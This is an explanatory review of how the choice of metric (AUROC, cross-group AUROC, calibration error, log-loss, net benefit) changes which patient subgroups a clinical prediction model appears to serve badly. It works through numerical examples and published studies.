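# Choosing the performance metric that defines subgroup disparity in clinical prediction models

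## Risk scores, patient subgroups and the meaning of a performance disparity

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's data to estimate the probability of a health outcome. Diagnostic models estimate the chance that the patient has a condition now, and prognostic models estimate the chance of a later event, such as readmission or death. Clinicians use this probability, called the patient's risk score, to decide who gets a treatment, a test or closer attention. A model can work well for most patients and badly for some, so researchers also check it within subgroups, which are sets of patients who share an age band, a sex, a race or ethnicity, or a coexisting disease. If the model performs worse in one subgroup than in another, it has a performance disparity. Whether researchers find a disparity, and in which subgroup, depends on how they measure performance.

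In *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, Brajer, Cozzi and colleagues (2020) describe a model to predict which adults admitted to hospital would die during that stay. They built it at Duke University Health System from the records of 43,180 hospitalisations, 3.0% of which ended in death. Its inputs are the patient's demographic details, laboratory results, vital signs and medications, all recorded between arrival and the order to admit.

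The score is a probability of death, and the outcome is a discharge that the hospital records as "expired". The team set the alert threshold at 0.075 because one in five test patients above it died. For a hospital with 100 admissions a day, this means about six alerts a day, one of them correct. An alert was meant to prompt a conversation about the patient's goals of care, which Duke's clinicians wanted to hold more often in the first days of a stay. A lower threshold of 0.04 would catch 61% of the deaths instead of about half, but would produce twelve alerts a day.

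Duke's clinicians did not see the scores during the two-month live test. At Stanford, a similar model was in use on the wards by 2022. Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, report that any inpatient whose predicted risk of death in the following months exceeds 0.25 appears in a "Recommended for Advance Care Planning" column in the hospital's record system.

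Both teams looked at subgroups. Brajer and colleagues found that the share of deaths their alerts caught, and the share of alerts that were right, varied with age, race and sex. Lu and colleagues found no difference by sex, but their model missed more of the high-risk patients among Hispanic or Latino men whose record gives their race as "Other". (Their outcome was a clinician's judgement that the patient's death within a year would be no surprise, not the death itself, so this result is only as good as those judgements.)

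An overall figure would not have shown any of this. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) give the extreme case of a system that is right about all 90 people from one group in a test set and wrong about all 10 from another, yet has an overall accuracy of 90%. They also point out that an evaluation reporting only false positive rates will not uncover a disparity in false negative rates. Similarly, an evaluation of a risk score that reports only one metric can miss a disparity in another.

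### Four ways to score a risk score

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reviewed 32 performance measures. They recommend that every evaluation report AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the scores of patients with and without the outcome. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), keeps that list. Log-loss is not on the list, but it matters here because most models minimise it in training.

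**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination in the statistical sense: how well the scores separate patients who have the outcome from those who do not. Draw one patient at random from each set. AUROC is the probability that the patient with the outcome has the higher score, with half credit for a tie:

AUROC = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ · P(s₁ = s₀)

Here s₁ is the score of the patient with the outcome and s₀ is the score of the patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 means the scores separate patients with and without the outcome no better than chance, and 1 means they separate them perfectly. The Duke model's AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.89 across hospitals and years. A subgroup's AUROC compares patients within that subgroup, while a cross-group AUROC compares patients from two different subgroups.

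AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against the more extensive operation.

**Calibration** is the agreement between predicted risks and observed outcome rates. Write c(s) for the observed rate among patients with score s. A model is calibrated if c(s) = s at every score, so that of the patients who get a score of 10%, one in ten has the outcome. The absolute calibration error, or ACE, is the average distance from that ideal:

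ACE = (1/N) · Σ |sᵢ − c(sᵢ)|

N is the number of patients and sᵢ is the score of patient i. Analysts have to estimate c(s) from the data because it can't be observed directly, and their choice of method affects the result. The formula also weights overestimates and underestimates of risk equally, which a doctor would not.

**Log-loss** compares each score with what happened to the patient, where yᵢ is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if not:

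Log-loss = −(1/N) · Σ [yᵢ · ln sᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) · ln(1 − sᵢ)]

Lower log-loss is better. A patient who dies after a score of 35% adds 1.05 to the sum, and one who dies after a score of 5% adds 3.00. Some authors report log-loss as a plain sum, but comparing subgroups of different sizes requires the average. Log-loss is strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities achieve the best expected value. The true probabilities also achieve the best AUROC and net benefit, but some wrong scores can tie with them.

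**Net benefit** judges the decisions that follow from the scores. Fix a threshold t and act on every patient whose score reaches it. Let TP be the number of those patients who have the outcome and FP the number who do not:

Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) · t/(1 − t)

The factor t/(1 − t) is the odds of the threshold. A doctor who acts at a risk of 10% accepts up to nine needless interventions for each needed one, so each false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive. At a threshold of 0.10, the Duke model would raise 1.1 true and 3.7 false alerts per 100 admissions. Its net benefit is (1.1 − 3.7/9)/100, or about 0.007, which is equivalent to finding seven dying patients in every 1,000 admissions with no false alarms. Acting on nobody has a net benefit of 0, while acting on everybody would have a net benefit of about −0.08 because so few patients die.

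### Gaps and worst-case values

There are two common ways to reduce a metric's subgroup values to one number. The gap is the difference between subgroups, usually between the best and the worst. The worst-case value is the value in the worst-performing subgroup, such as the lowest AUROC or net benefit, or the highest ACE or log-loss.

*Clinical risk prediction models for worsening heart failure events and all-cause mortality* reports an overall AUROC of 0.875 for a recent model of death within a year among adults with mild-to-moderate kidney disease. Across racial and ethnic groups, the AUROC ranges from 0.724 for Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients to 0.971 for American Indian or Alaska Native patients, a gap of 0.247. If the model became slightly worse for American Indian or Alaska Native patients, the gap would shrink but the worst-group AUROC would still be 0.724.

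In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) note that AUROC drops from 0.90 to 0.80 and from 0.70 to 0.60 are equal in size but may have quite different clinical meanings. It also matters whether the gap is expressed as a difference or a ratio. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a system misses 1% of women and 10% of non-binary people. The difference is only nine percentage points, but non-binary people are missed ten times as often. Matos and colleagues prefer to check whether performance reaches an acceptable minimum in every group, which depends on the worst-performing group.

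The worst-case value often rests on little data. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, studied in-hospital death among 212,140 Stanford patients. The cohort included 24,638 people aged 18 to 29, about 170 of whom died. A subgroup with so few deaths can have the worst measured performance partly by chance.

### Three groups with the same outcome rate

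Real subgroups differ in many ways at once, and a difference in outcome rate alone can change some metrics. In the Stanford data, subgroups with higher death rates had higher log-loss, with few exceptions. The following example therefore uses three groups with the same outcome rate. Each group has 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have the outcome. Half of the patients in each group are at lower risk and half are at higher risk.

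- In group A the true risks are 5% and 35%, and the scores equal them.
- In group B the true risks are 15% and 25%, and the scores equal them.
- In group C the true risks are 5% and 35%, as in A, but the scores are half as large: 2.5% and 17.5%.

AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one patient who had the outcome and one who did not, in which the patient with the outcome has the higher score. Ties count as half. Each group has 200 × 800 = 160,000 such pairs. In group A, 25 of the patients with the outcome are in the lower half and 175 in the higher half; the patients without it split 475 and 325. This gives 175 × 475 = 83,125 pairs in the right order and 175 × 325 + 25 × 475 = 68,750 ties, so AUROC is (83,125 + 34,375)/160,000 = 0.734. Group B has 125 × 425 = 53,125 pairs in the right order and 78,750 ties, which gives 0.578. Group C has the same order of scores as A and therefore the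 same AUROC.

The calibration error is zero in A and B, where every score equals the true risk. In C, the scores are 2.5 percentage points too low in one half and 17.5 points too low in the other. The average error is 10 points, so ACE is 0.10.

Log-loss is the average over the two halves, with the two possible outcomes in each half weighted by their true probabilities. In A the lower half contributes −(0.05 · ln 0.05 + 0.95 · ln 0.95) = 0.199 and the higher half 0.647, for an average of 0.423. In B the halves contribute 0.423 and 0.562, for an average of 0.493. In C the true risks are still the weights, but the logarithms use the halved scores, so the halves contribute 0.208 and 0.735, for an average of 0.472. A model that gave every patient a score of 20% would have a log-loss of 0.500, only slightly worse than B's.

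At a threshold of 20%, a false positive counts a quarter as much as a true positive. In A the model flags the higher half, 175 patients with the outcome and 325 without, so the net benefit is (175 − 325/4)/1,000 = 0.094. In B it flags 125 patients with the outcome and 375 without, so the net benefit is 0.031. In C no score reaches 20%, so the model flags nobody and its net benefit is 0, although 175 patients in the higher half will have the outcome.

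| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Worst group | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True risks | 5%, 35% | 15%, 25% | 5%, 35% | | |
| Risk scores | 5%, 35% | 15%, 25% | 2.5%, 17.5% | | |
| AUROC | 0.734 | 0.578 | 0.734 | B | 0.156 |
| ACE | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | C | 0.10 |
| Log-loss | 0.423 | 0.493 | 0.472 | B | 0.070 |
| Net benefit at 20% | 0.094 | 0.031 | 0 | C | 0.094 |

For the same patients, B is worst by AUROC and log-loss, and C is worst by calibration and net benefit. Someone who reported only AUROC would conclude that the model serves C as well as A, even though it would leave every high-risk patient in C untreated. But C's net benefit of zero depends on the threshold. At 15%, the model would flag the higher-risk half of C, and C would have the same net benefit as A.

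The two groups also need different remedies. C's scores are half the true risks, so doubling them corrects the scale and makes its row of numbers the same as A's. C's AUROC stays at 0.734.

Rescaling B's scores cannot improve log-loss, because they already equal the true risk given the model's inputs, and any change that keeps their order leaves AUROC at 0.578. The model needs more information about B's patients. Suppose they are just like A's, half at 5% risk and half at 35%, but the model's measurements are so noisy that a third of each half looks as if it belonged to the other. The patients who look safer are then two-thirds at 5% and one-third at 35%, which averages 15%. Those who look sicker average 25%, so these averages match B's scores. A test without this noise would give B the same scores as A. Alternatively, B's patients may differ less from one another in their true risk, and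 no available test would separate them. The four metrics would be the same in both cases. Van Calster and colleagues treat poor discrimination as a reason to look for other predictors. Pfohl and colleagues likewise suggest larger samples or features that reduce the noise.

An easy way to close the AUROC gap is to make the scores worse for A and C by giving a randomly chosen third of the patients in each half the other half's score. All three groups then have an AUROC of 0.578 and the gap is zero, but nobody in B is better off and the worst-case value is unchanged. Pfohl and colleagues describe a milder version of this as a known problem with training methods that force a metric to be equal across groups: often no group gains, and the model's fit or calibration can get worse for all of them.

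This raises the questions of which metric should define the disparity and whether training can target the disparity once the metric is chosen. Matos and colleagues counted 63 fairness metrics in 42 articles, and only one of the metrics measures clinical usefulness. Ordinary pooled training minimises the average log-loss over all patients, regardless of group. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead repeatedly shifts weight to the subgroup on which the model performs worst. In this example, the extra weight goes to C if "worst" means the largest calibration error, but if it means the highest log-loss, the weight goes to B, whose scores training cannot improve without new data.

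## AUROC by subgroup: what it detects and what it misses

Researchers often look for a disparity by comparing the AUROC within each subgroup. This shows whether the model ranks patients as well in one group as in another. It does not show whether predicted risks are too high or too low, or how the model ranks patients in one group against patients in another. A subgroup's AUROC also depends on how much its members differ in risk.

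### Counting pairs

Suppose a heart failure clinic uses a model to predict each patient's risk of returning to hospital within six months. Seven patients have long records at the hospital. The three who return have scores of 88%, 72% and 32%, and the four who stay well have scores of 48%, 28%, 20% and 12%. Pairing each patient who returns with each who stays well gives 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. The patients at 88% and 72% outrank all four who stay well, and the patient at 32% outranks three of them. The patient who returns has the higher score in 11 of the 12 pairs, so AUROC is 0.917.

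The clinic also has seven newer patients who are exactly as ill as the first seven, and three of them return too. Their earlier admissions are in another hospital's records, so the model gives each of them a quarter of the score they should have: 22%, 18% and 8% for the three who return, and 12%, 7%, 5% and 3% for the rest. The order within the group is the same, so AUROC is again 0.917, but the scores are far too low. They add up to 0.75 expected readmissions, compared with 3 for the first seven patients, although three patients returned in each group.

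As with the ADNEX scores, only the order of the predicted risks matters, so halving or squaring every risk in a subgroup would not change that subgroup's AUROC.

Models in use can rank patients within a subgroup well and still misestimate their risk. Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander*, tested the American Heart Association's PREVENT equations, which estimate ten-year cardiovascular risk, on 542,848 members of a Californian health system. They used Harrell's C index, a version of AUROC for outcomes that patients reach at different times. It is the probability that, of two patients, the one who has the event sooner has the higher score, counting only pairs whose order is clear from the records. Chinese adults had the highest C index, 0.806, yet the basic equation overstated their risk by 29%. White adults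 had a C index of 0.764, and the equation understated their risk by 16%.

The team also ran a fuller version of PREVENT with extra laboratory and neighbourhood data. Among White adults, the C index rose from 0.764 to 0.767, but the ratio of predicted to observed risk fell from 0.84 to 0.63, a larger underestimate. Choosing between the two versions on the C index alone would therefore have favoured the one with worse calibration.

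### How the spread of risk limits AUROC

Now suppose a model gives every patient their true risk. Its AUROC still depends on the patients. Take two of them, with risks p and q, where p is the larger. The chance that the first has the outcome and the second does not is p(1 − q), and the chance of the reverse is q(1 − p). The difference between these is p − q. Right orderings therefore outnumber wrong ones only to the extent that risks differ. Let μ be the outcome rate and D the average difference in risk between two patients drawn at random. Averaging over all pairs gives

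AUROC = ½ + D / (4μ(1 − μ))

If everyone in a group has the same risk, D is zero and AUROC is 0.5, even though no model could do better with the same information. At an outcome rate of 20%, a D of 15 percentage points gives an AUROC of 0.734, and a D of 5 points gives 0.578. These are the values for groups A and B in the earlier three-group example.

*External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* reports evidence of this from a coronary heart disease model tested in many studies. The C index was about 0.05 higher for each five-year increase in the standard deviation of participants' age. In the same paper, QRISK2, a British cardiovascular risk score, was tested in 364 general practices and had a lower C index in those with older patients and more smokers. A narrower spread of risk or weaker predictor effects in those populations could explain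 this, but the paper does not determine the cause.

The effect is especially strong when the subgroup variable also predicts the outcome. Suppose a model gives everyone their correct risk, which is 2% for each of 1,000 younger people and 20% for each of 1,000 older people. Within each age group all scores tie, so AUROC is 0.5, but over all 2,000 people it is 0.73. Half of the pairs in the overall figure match an older person who had the outcome with a younger one who did not, and the model ranks all of those pairs correctly. The AUROCs within each age group exclude these easy comparisons.

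Livingstone, Guthrie and colleagues (2022, *Predictive performance of a competing risk cardiovascular prediction tool CRISK*) found this pattern for QRISK3, the successor to QRISK2, in a held-out test set of nearly a million British patients.

| Age | C index, women | C index, men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All ages | 0.863 | 0.832 |
| 25–44 | 0.765 | 0.740 |
| 45–64 | 0.708 | 0.679 |
| 65–74 | 0.641 | 0.606 |
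| 75–84 | 0.613 | 0.590 |

The AUROC in every age band is far below the overall AUROC. The two oldest bands also span ten years instead of twenty, so there is even less difference in age to rank patients by.

The team built a model, CRISK-CCI, that accounts for deaths from other causes and patients' other illnesses. QRISK3 overstated risk in older women, while CRISK-CCI was very well calibrated for them. In women aged 75 to 84, CRISK-CCI had a C index of 0.616, against 0.613 for QRISK3. The large improvement in calibration barely changed the C index, which was still not far above chance.

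### Ranking patients across groups

If a nurse at the clinic has time to call four of the fourteen patients, she calls those with the highest scores, which are 88%, 72%, 48% and 32%. All four have long records, and one of them would have stayed well anyway. None of the newer patients gets a call, though three of them will be back in hospital. With correct scores, she would have called two patients from each group, all of whom were going to return to hospital.

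The two within-group AUROCs are equal and give no hint of this. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, introduced a measure that does, which they called xAUC. It is a cross-group AUROC:

xAUC(a, b) = P(score of a patient with the outcome from group a > score of a patient without it from group b)

In the clinic, the model ranks a newer patient who returns above a long-record patient who stays well in only 3 of 12 pairs, an xAUC of 0.25. It ranks a long-record patient who returns above a newer patient who stays well in all 12 pairs, an xAUC of 1.

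Kallus and Zhou also proved that overall AUROC is a weighted average of all the within-group and cross-group values:

AUROC = Σₐ Σ_b P(group a | outcome) · P(group b | no outcome) · xAUC(a, b)

When a and b are the same group, xAUC(a, b) is the within-group AUROC. Here each of the four weights is ¼, so overall AUROC is (0.917 + 0.917 + 0.25 + 1)/4 = 0.771. With correct scores it would have been 0.917.

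The weights use each group's share of the patients with the outcome and its share of the patients without it, as *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) shows for two groups. Using each group's share of the whole population instead gives a different overall AUROC if outcome rates differ between groups. In the age example, this would put a weight of ¼ on each term and produce an overall AUROC of 0.5 instead of 0.73.

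Kallus and Zhou found cross-group gaps in several datasets. In the Framingham heart study, they fitted a model of ten-year coronary heart disease to data on 4,658 people. The within-group AUROC was 0.768 for both men and women, but the model ranked men who developed the disease above women who did not 79.5% of the time, and women who developed it above men who did not only 73.7% of the time. Their largest gap came from COMPAS, a dataset on criminal reoffending. Black defendants who did not reoffend were ranked as safer than white defendants who reoffended violently 60% of the time, while white defendants who did not reoffend were ranked as safer than Black defendants who reoffended violently 81% of the time, even though within-group AUROC was slightly higher for Black defendants.

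Comparing only cross-group AUROCs can also miss a disparity. In *Minimax AUC Fairness*, Yang, Ko and colleagues (2022) constructed synthetic scores with equal cross-group AUROCs but unequal within-group ones. They conclude that a fair ranking needs all four values to be equal, and they train models to raise the lowest.

A cross-group gap can occur even when the model's scores are accurate. In the age example every score is the true risk, yet an older person with the outcome always outranks a younger person without it, and a younger person with the outcome never outranks an older person without it, so the gap is 1, the largest possible. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that if outcome rates differ, calling the gap unfair assumes that people with the same outcome should face the same chance of misranking regardless of group. The Framingham gap may partly reflect men's higher risk of heart disease.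 Rescaling one group's scores can remove such a gap, and when Kallus and Zhou did this for Framingham, overall AUROC hardly changed (0.771 before and 0.772 after). But if the original scores were accurate, the same score would then mean a different risk for a man than for a woman.

### One number per group

With k subgroups there are k² within-group and cross-group values, so three racial groups already produce nine. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, propose one value per subgroup instead. Their group-level AUROC counts every pair in which at least one of the two patients belongs to the subgroup, and their group-level C index does the same for outcomes with follow-up times. (The idea has a precedent: *Development and evaluation of cardiovascular disease risk prediction models*, a study of patients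 with type 2 diabetes, compares PREVENT with a newer model using a similar statistic, the concordance fraction.)

They argue that hospitals and clinics usually apply the same threshold to everyone, so what counts as high risk depends on the whole population. They applied the new statistics to PREVENT's predictions of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease. The test set had 166,088 patients from a US health records database, of whom 2,934 had an event.

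| Subgroup | C index, within group | C index, group level | AUROC, within group | AUROC, group level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public insurance | 0.683 | 0.630 | 0.676 | 0.825 |
| Asian | 0.769 | 0.840 | 0.785 | 0.710 |
| Black | 0.777 | 0.765 | 0.772 | 0.790 |
| White | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.773 | 0.789 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.779 | 0.841 | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| Not Hispanic or Latino | 0.789 | 0.775 | 0.777 | 0.785 |

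The within-group values differ little by race or ethnicity, but the group-level values differ a good deal. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence of disparities that the usual analysis misses. The gap in C index between publicly and privately insured patients grew from 0.104 to 0.186.

The two group-level statistics, the C index and AUROC, give conflicting results. Asian patients have the best C index of the three racial groups and the worst AUROC. Patients with public insurance lose 0.053 on one statistic and gain 0.149 on the other. Wang and colleagues describe the two patterns as related but not identical, which understates the conflict. One possible cause is follow-up time. AUROC counts everyone without a recorded event as healthy, however short their follow-up, while the C index drops the pairs it cannot order. Groups with different lengths of follow-up would then contribute different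 mixtures of pairs that are easy and hard to rank.

The earlier examples show why the mixture matters. In the age example, where the model is exactly right, the group-level AUROC is 0.889 for younger people and 0.742 for older people. In the clinic example, where the model fails only the newer patients, it is 0.722 for both groups, because the statistic counts the same cross-group pairs for each. Wang and colleagues say this symmetry makes the number simpler to interpret, but it also means the number may not show which group the model fails. They acknowledge that they have not fully worked out the statistics' properties, that values for small groups are very uncertain, and that neither statistic measures calibration.

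### Whether to use the cross-group measures

Matos and colleagues recommend comparing within-group AUROCs, provided the analyst also reports a calibration measure by group. They advise against xAUC and several related measures for now because the motivation is unclear, the instructions for computing them are thin, and hardly anyone has tested them in clinical settings. They add that some could become acceptable after more research. Their database search ended in October 2024, so their advice does not cover the group-level statistics that Wang and colleagues published in August 2026. Those statistics have also had little testing, since the evidence for them so far comes from one set of equations on one database.

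*Towards Fair Predictions* (Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026), from the same Duke University group, makes the opposing case for settings where resources are scarce, and extends xAUC to outcomes with follow-up times. Its example is scores such as the Kidney Failure Risk Equation, which doctors use to decide who sees a kidney specialist first. When places are limited, patients from all groups compete for them, and a within-group AUROC doesn't measure how patients rank against those in other groups. The paper also argues that order matters more than calibration here. If scores match observed rates in each group, patients with higher scores have the outcome more often, so the ranking can be uninformative but not backwards. The paper therefore goes too far when it claims that a perfectly calibrated model could order patients entirely wrongly.

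Checking calibration by group would also have found the clinic's problem, because the scores predicted 0.75 readmissions among the newer patients and three occurred. Once the scores are calibrated in every group, the cross-group values depend only on how risk is distributed in each group, as in the age example. So the advice from Matos and colleagues seems right for finding faults in a model. The cross-group values are still worth computing when a fixed number of places goes to the patients with the highest scores, because they measure how often a patient who needs a place ranks below a patient from another group who doesn't need one.

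### When a low subgroup AUROC points to a defect

Analysts can estimate how much of a low AUROC comes from the spread of risk. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* describes a benchmark called the model-based c-statistic, which is the AUROC to expect in a given set of patients if the model is correct. For a yes-or-no outcome it needs only the scores:

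Expected AUROC = Σ sᵢ(1 − sⱼ) · [sᵢ > sⱼ] / Σ sᵢ(1 − sⱼ)

The sums run over all ordered pairs of different patients. The bracket is 1 if patient i's score is higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise, and each pair counts in proportion to the chance that patient i has the outcome and patient j does not. If the observed AUROC in a subgroup is well below this expected value, the model's predictor weights probably do not suit that subgroup, and refitting may help. If the observed and expected values agree, the low AUROC comes from a narrow range of scores. For small groups, where a direct count of pairs is unstable, *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* adjusts the predictions to the group's own data before computing the expected value.

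Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, suggest a related check, which reweights the whole population so that its scores have the same distribution as the subgroup's and then compares the model's performance in the two groups. Any remaining difference is evidence that the same score corresponds to a different risk in the subgroup. They warn that a poorly fitted model can pass this check.

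Neither check can distinguish patients who are alike from patients whom the model measures poorly, the two possibilities for group B in the earlier example. The results in *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) are hard to interpret for this reason. The model's AUROC falls from 0.928 in patients under 40 to 0.887 in those aged 70 to 84, while the outcome rate rises from 27% to 57%. The paper says a different mix of patients is consistent with the fall but not proven to cause it. The model's calibration error also rises, from 0.096 to 0.136, so its scores for older patients are less accurate as well as worse at ranking them.

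The evidence is much clearer when two models score the same patients, because the spread of true risk is then identical. Among men aged 75 to 84, Livingstone and colleagues found a C index of 0.594 for CRISK, the version of their model without the other illnesses, and 0.570 for CRISK-CCI. The confidence intervals do not overlap, so CRISK-CCI ranks those men worse. The C index of 0.616 for women of the same age means that the score gives a doctor little help in choosing which of them to treat. It is not a sign that the model is wrong about their risk, because the scores agree with observed rates.

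## Calibration by subgroup: curves, summary errors and repair

In the heart failure clinic, the newer patients' scores were a quarter of what they should have been. Their AUROC did not show this, but comparing expected with actual readmissions did. An analyst can make the same comparison in any subgroup and then plot a full calibration curve.

### Checking one subgroup

The simplest check, called calibration-in-the-large, compares the average score with the observed outcome rate, often as the ratio of expected to observed outcomes. For the newer patients, this ratio is 0.75/3, or 0.25.

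The average can be right while the individual scores are wrong. Suppose a model gives group B in the earlier three-group example the scores that belong to group A. Half of B's patients then score 5% when their true risk is 15%, and the other half score 35% when it is 25%. The average score is 20%, and so is the outcome rate. To catch this, the analyst fits a logistic regression of the outcome on the log-odds of the score:

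ln(c/(1 − c)) = a + b · ln(s/(1 − s))

Here c is the outcome rate among patients with score s. In a calibrated model the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1. A slope below 1 means that high scores are too high and low scores are too low. In this example b is 0.27.

A calibration line, which has only an intercept and a slope, can miss a bend in the calibration curve. Suppose a model scores 300 patients, 100 each at 10%, 20% and 30%, and 12, 15 and 33 of them, respectively, have the outcome. The model predicts 60 outcomes and 60 occur, and the calibration slope is 1.00. But the patients who score 20% have an outcome rate of 15%, so a doctor who treats patients above a risk of 18% would treat all 100 of them even though their risk is below that threshold.

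Only the full calibration curve shows this. Analysts draw it either by averaging the outcomes within bins of similar scores or by using loess, a regression that estimates each point of the curve mainly from patients with nearby scores. In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) draw a loess curve for each group and resample the patients many times to put an interval around it.

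### Group calibration and sufficiency

Let c_g(s) be the outcome rate among patients in group g with score s. A model satisfies group calibration if c_g(s) = s for every group and score, so that each group's calibration curve is the diagonal. Sufficiency is weaker and requires only that all groups share one curve, which may lie off the diagonal.

A model that reports half of every patient's true risk satisfies sufficiency but not group calibration. A doctor who wants to treat patients with a true risk of at least 20% can treat exactly those patients by using a score threshold of 10%. The clinic's model fails sufficiency. A patient with a long record and a newer patient both score 12%, but their true risks are 12% and 48%, so no single score threshold treats both correctly.

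Some fairness proposals instead require separation, meaning that patients with the same outcome should have the same distribution of scores whatever their group. Separation and group calibration cannot both hold if outcome rates differ, so Petersen and colleagues reject separation for risk scores. They add that group calibration is compatible with equal AUROCs, and give an example in which two groups with outcome rates of two-thirds and one-third have perfectly calibrated scores and identical AUROCs.

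### Reducing the curve to one number

The most common summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst sorts a group's patients into bins by score and compares the average outcome ȳ with the average score s̄ in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_m/n) · |ȳ_m − s̄_m|

The sum runs over the bins, n_m is the number of patients in bin m, and n is the size of the group. Bins may have equal width, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, or equal numbers of patients. The choice affects the ECE because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. If half of a group scores 2%, half scores 8% and everyone's true risk is 5%, the ECE is zero with one bin for scores below 10% and 0.03 with a separate bin for each half. Equal-width bins are therefore a poor choice for rare outcomes, because most patients have low scores and fall into the first bin.

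The Integrated Calibration Index (ICI) avoids bins by estimating the curve with loess, then averaging the absolute difference between each patient's score and the curve's value at that score. ACE is the same average with any estimate of the curve. For the 300 patients above, a logistic regression estimates the curve as the diagonal and gives an ACE of zero, while three bins give 0.033.

The choice of estimator can also change a conclusion about real models. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) applied a repair method to a decision tree trained on MEPS, a US survey of medical spending. With ten bins, the ECE in the worst subgroup fell from 0.261 to 0.156, a large improvement. With a smoothed ECE, which uses no bins, it fell from 0.166 to 0.155, which is within the noise. The two measures were generally closer in larger subgroups.

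An absolute error hides the direction of the mistake, whatever the estimator. Group B with A's scores has an ACE of 0.10, and so does group C, whose scores are half the true risks. But the model understates the risk of everyone in C, while in B it overstates the risk of the sicker half and understates the risk of the healthier half. The expected-to-observed ratios are 1.0 for B and 0.5 for C. Direction matters to patients because overestimates and underestimates can do very different amounts of harm at a treatment threshold, as Rothblum and Yona (2022) show in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*. Matos and colleagues advise caution with gaps in ECE or ACE between groups, whose behaviour researchers have hardly studied, and ask for a calibration plot of every subgroup alongside them.

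### Why small groups look worse

Even a perfect model has a positive ECE in a finite sample. Suppose the true risk and the score are both 20% for all n patients in a bin. The observed rate will still miss 20% by chance, and the average size of the miss is about

0.8 · √(0.2 × 0.8 / n)

With ten bins of equal size, a subgroup of 20,000 patients has 2,000 in each bin and an expected ECE of about 0.007, while a subgroup of 200 has 20 in each bin and an expected ECE of about 0.07. The model is equally well calibrated in both, but the small group appears to have ten times the error. The worst-case value will therefore often come from one of the smallest groups.

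Petersen and colleagues combined two existing remedies. The first squares the distance in each bin and subtracts ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(n − 1), an estimate of the sampling variance of the observed rate, because the expected squared distance exceeds the true one by that variance. The estimator then averages over the bins and takes the square root. The second remedy chooses the number of bins from the data, using as many as possible while the observed rates still rise from bin to bin and each bin holds at least ten patients.

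They tested this on simulated scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one version the true risk equalled the score, and in the other it equalled the square of the score, so the model overstated risk. They repeated each experiment 100 times. The usual ECE with 15 bins was strongly biased, especially for the well-calibrated model and in small samples. Each remedy reduced the bias, and the estimator that combined them did better than every other metric they tried. In clinical data most patients usually have low scores, so the simulation does not show how well the estimator works for rare outcomes. The estimator also squares the errors, which hides their direction just as absolute values do.

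Reducing an estimator's bias does not necessarily reduce its uncertainty. When the team applied the estimator to a model of reoffending among young people in Catalonia, with 4,652 records and 41 subgroups, the intervals for small groups were so wide that the team could conclude almost nothing about fairness. Results were clearer for a depression model built on national registry data from more than 400,000 people. Its overall calibration error was below 0.01, but some subgroups were distinctly worse calibrated than others, and these tended to be small. Petersen and colleagues recommend reporting each group's value with its interval instead of only a difference or ratio between groups.

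### Searching for subgroups that nobody listed

These methods assume that the analyst knows which subgroups to check. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, propose an "unfairness tree" that searches for them. It uses the signed error, the average of outcome minus score, so it distinguishes underprediction from overprediction.

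For each patient characteristic, such as age, the method orders patients by that characteristic and tracks the running shares of all observed outcomes and of all predicted risk. If the model is equally well calibrated at every age, the two shares rise together. The test statistic is the largest gap between them. To test whether the gap is larger than chance would produce, the method shuffles the patients' outcomes and predicted risks 500 times, keeping each patient's pair together, and recomputes the statistic each time. It then splits the patients on the characteristic with the strongest evidence of a difference and repeats the search within each part.

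Because both totals are shares, the method cannot detect an error that scales every patient's predicted risk by the same factor, such as halving it. It tests for differences between groups, so it is closer to sufficiency than to group calibration.

In simulations with 1,000 patients and a correct model, the tree split in 4.8% of runs, close to the intended 5%. When Neher and Wolfson distorted the scores so that a true risk of 20% became about 29% in the worst-affected patients, the tree split in 94% of runs. With a milder distortion, from 20% to about 22%, the tree identified a characteristic responsible for the error in only 6% of runs.

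The method also accounts for treatment, which affects any calibration check on a model in use. If doctors treat the patients with high scores and the treatment works, fewer of those patients have the outcome, and an accurate model seems to overstate risk. The method therefore compares scores with an estimate of the outcomes patients would have had without the treatment. This estimate is only as good as the data on why patients received the treatment.

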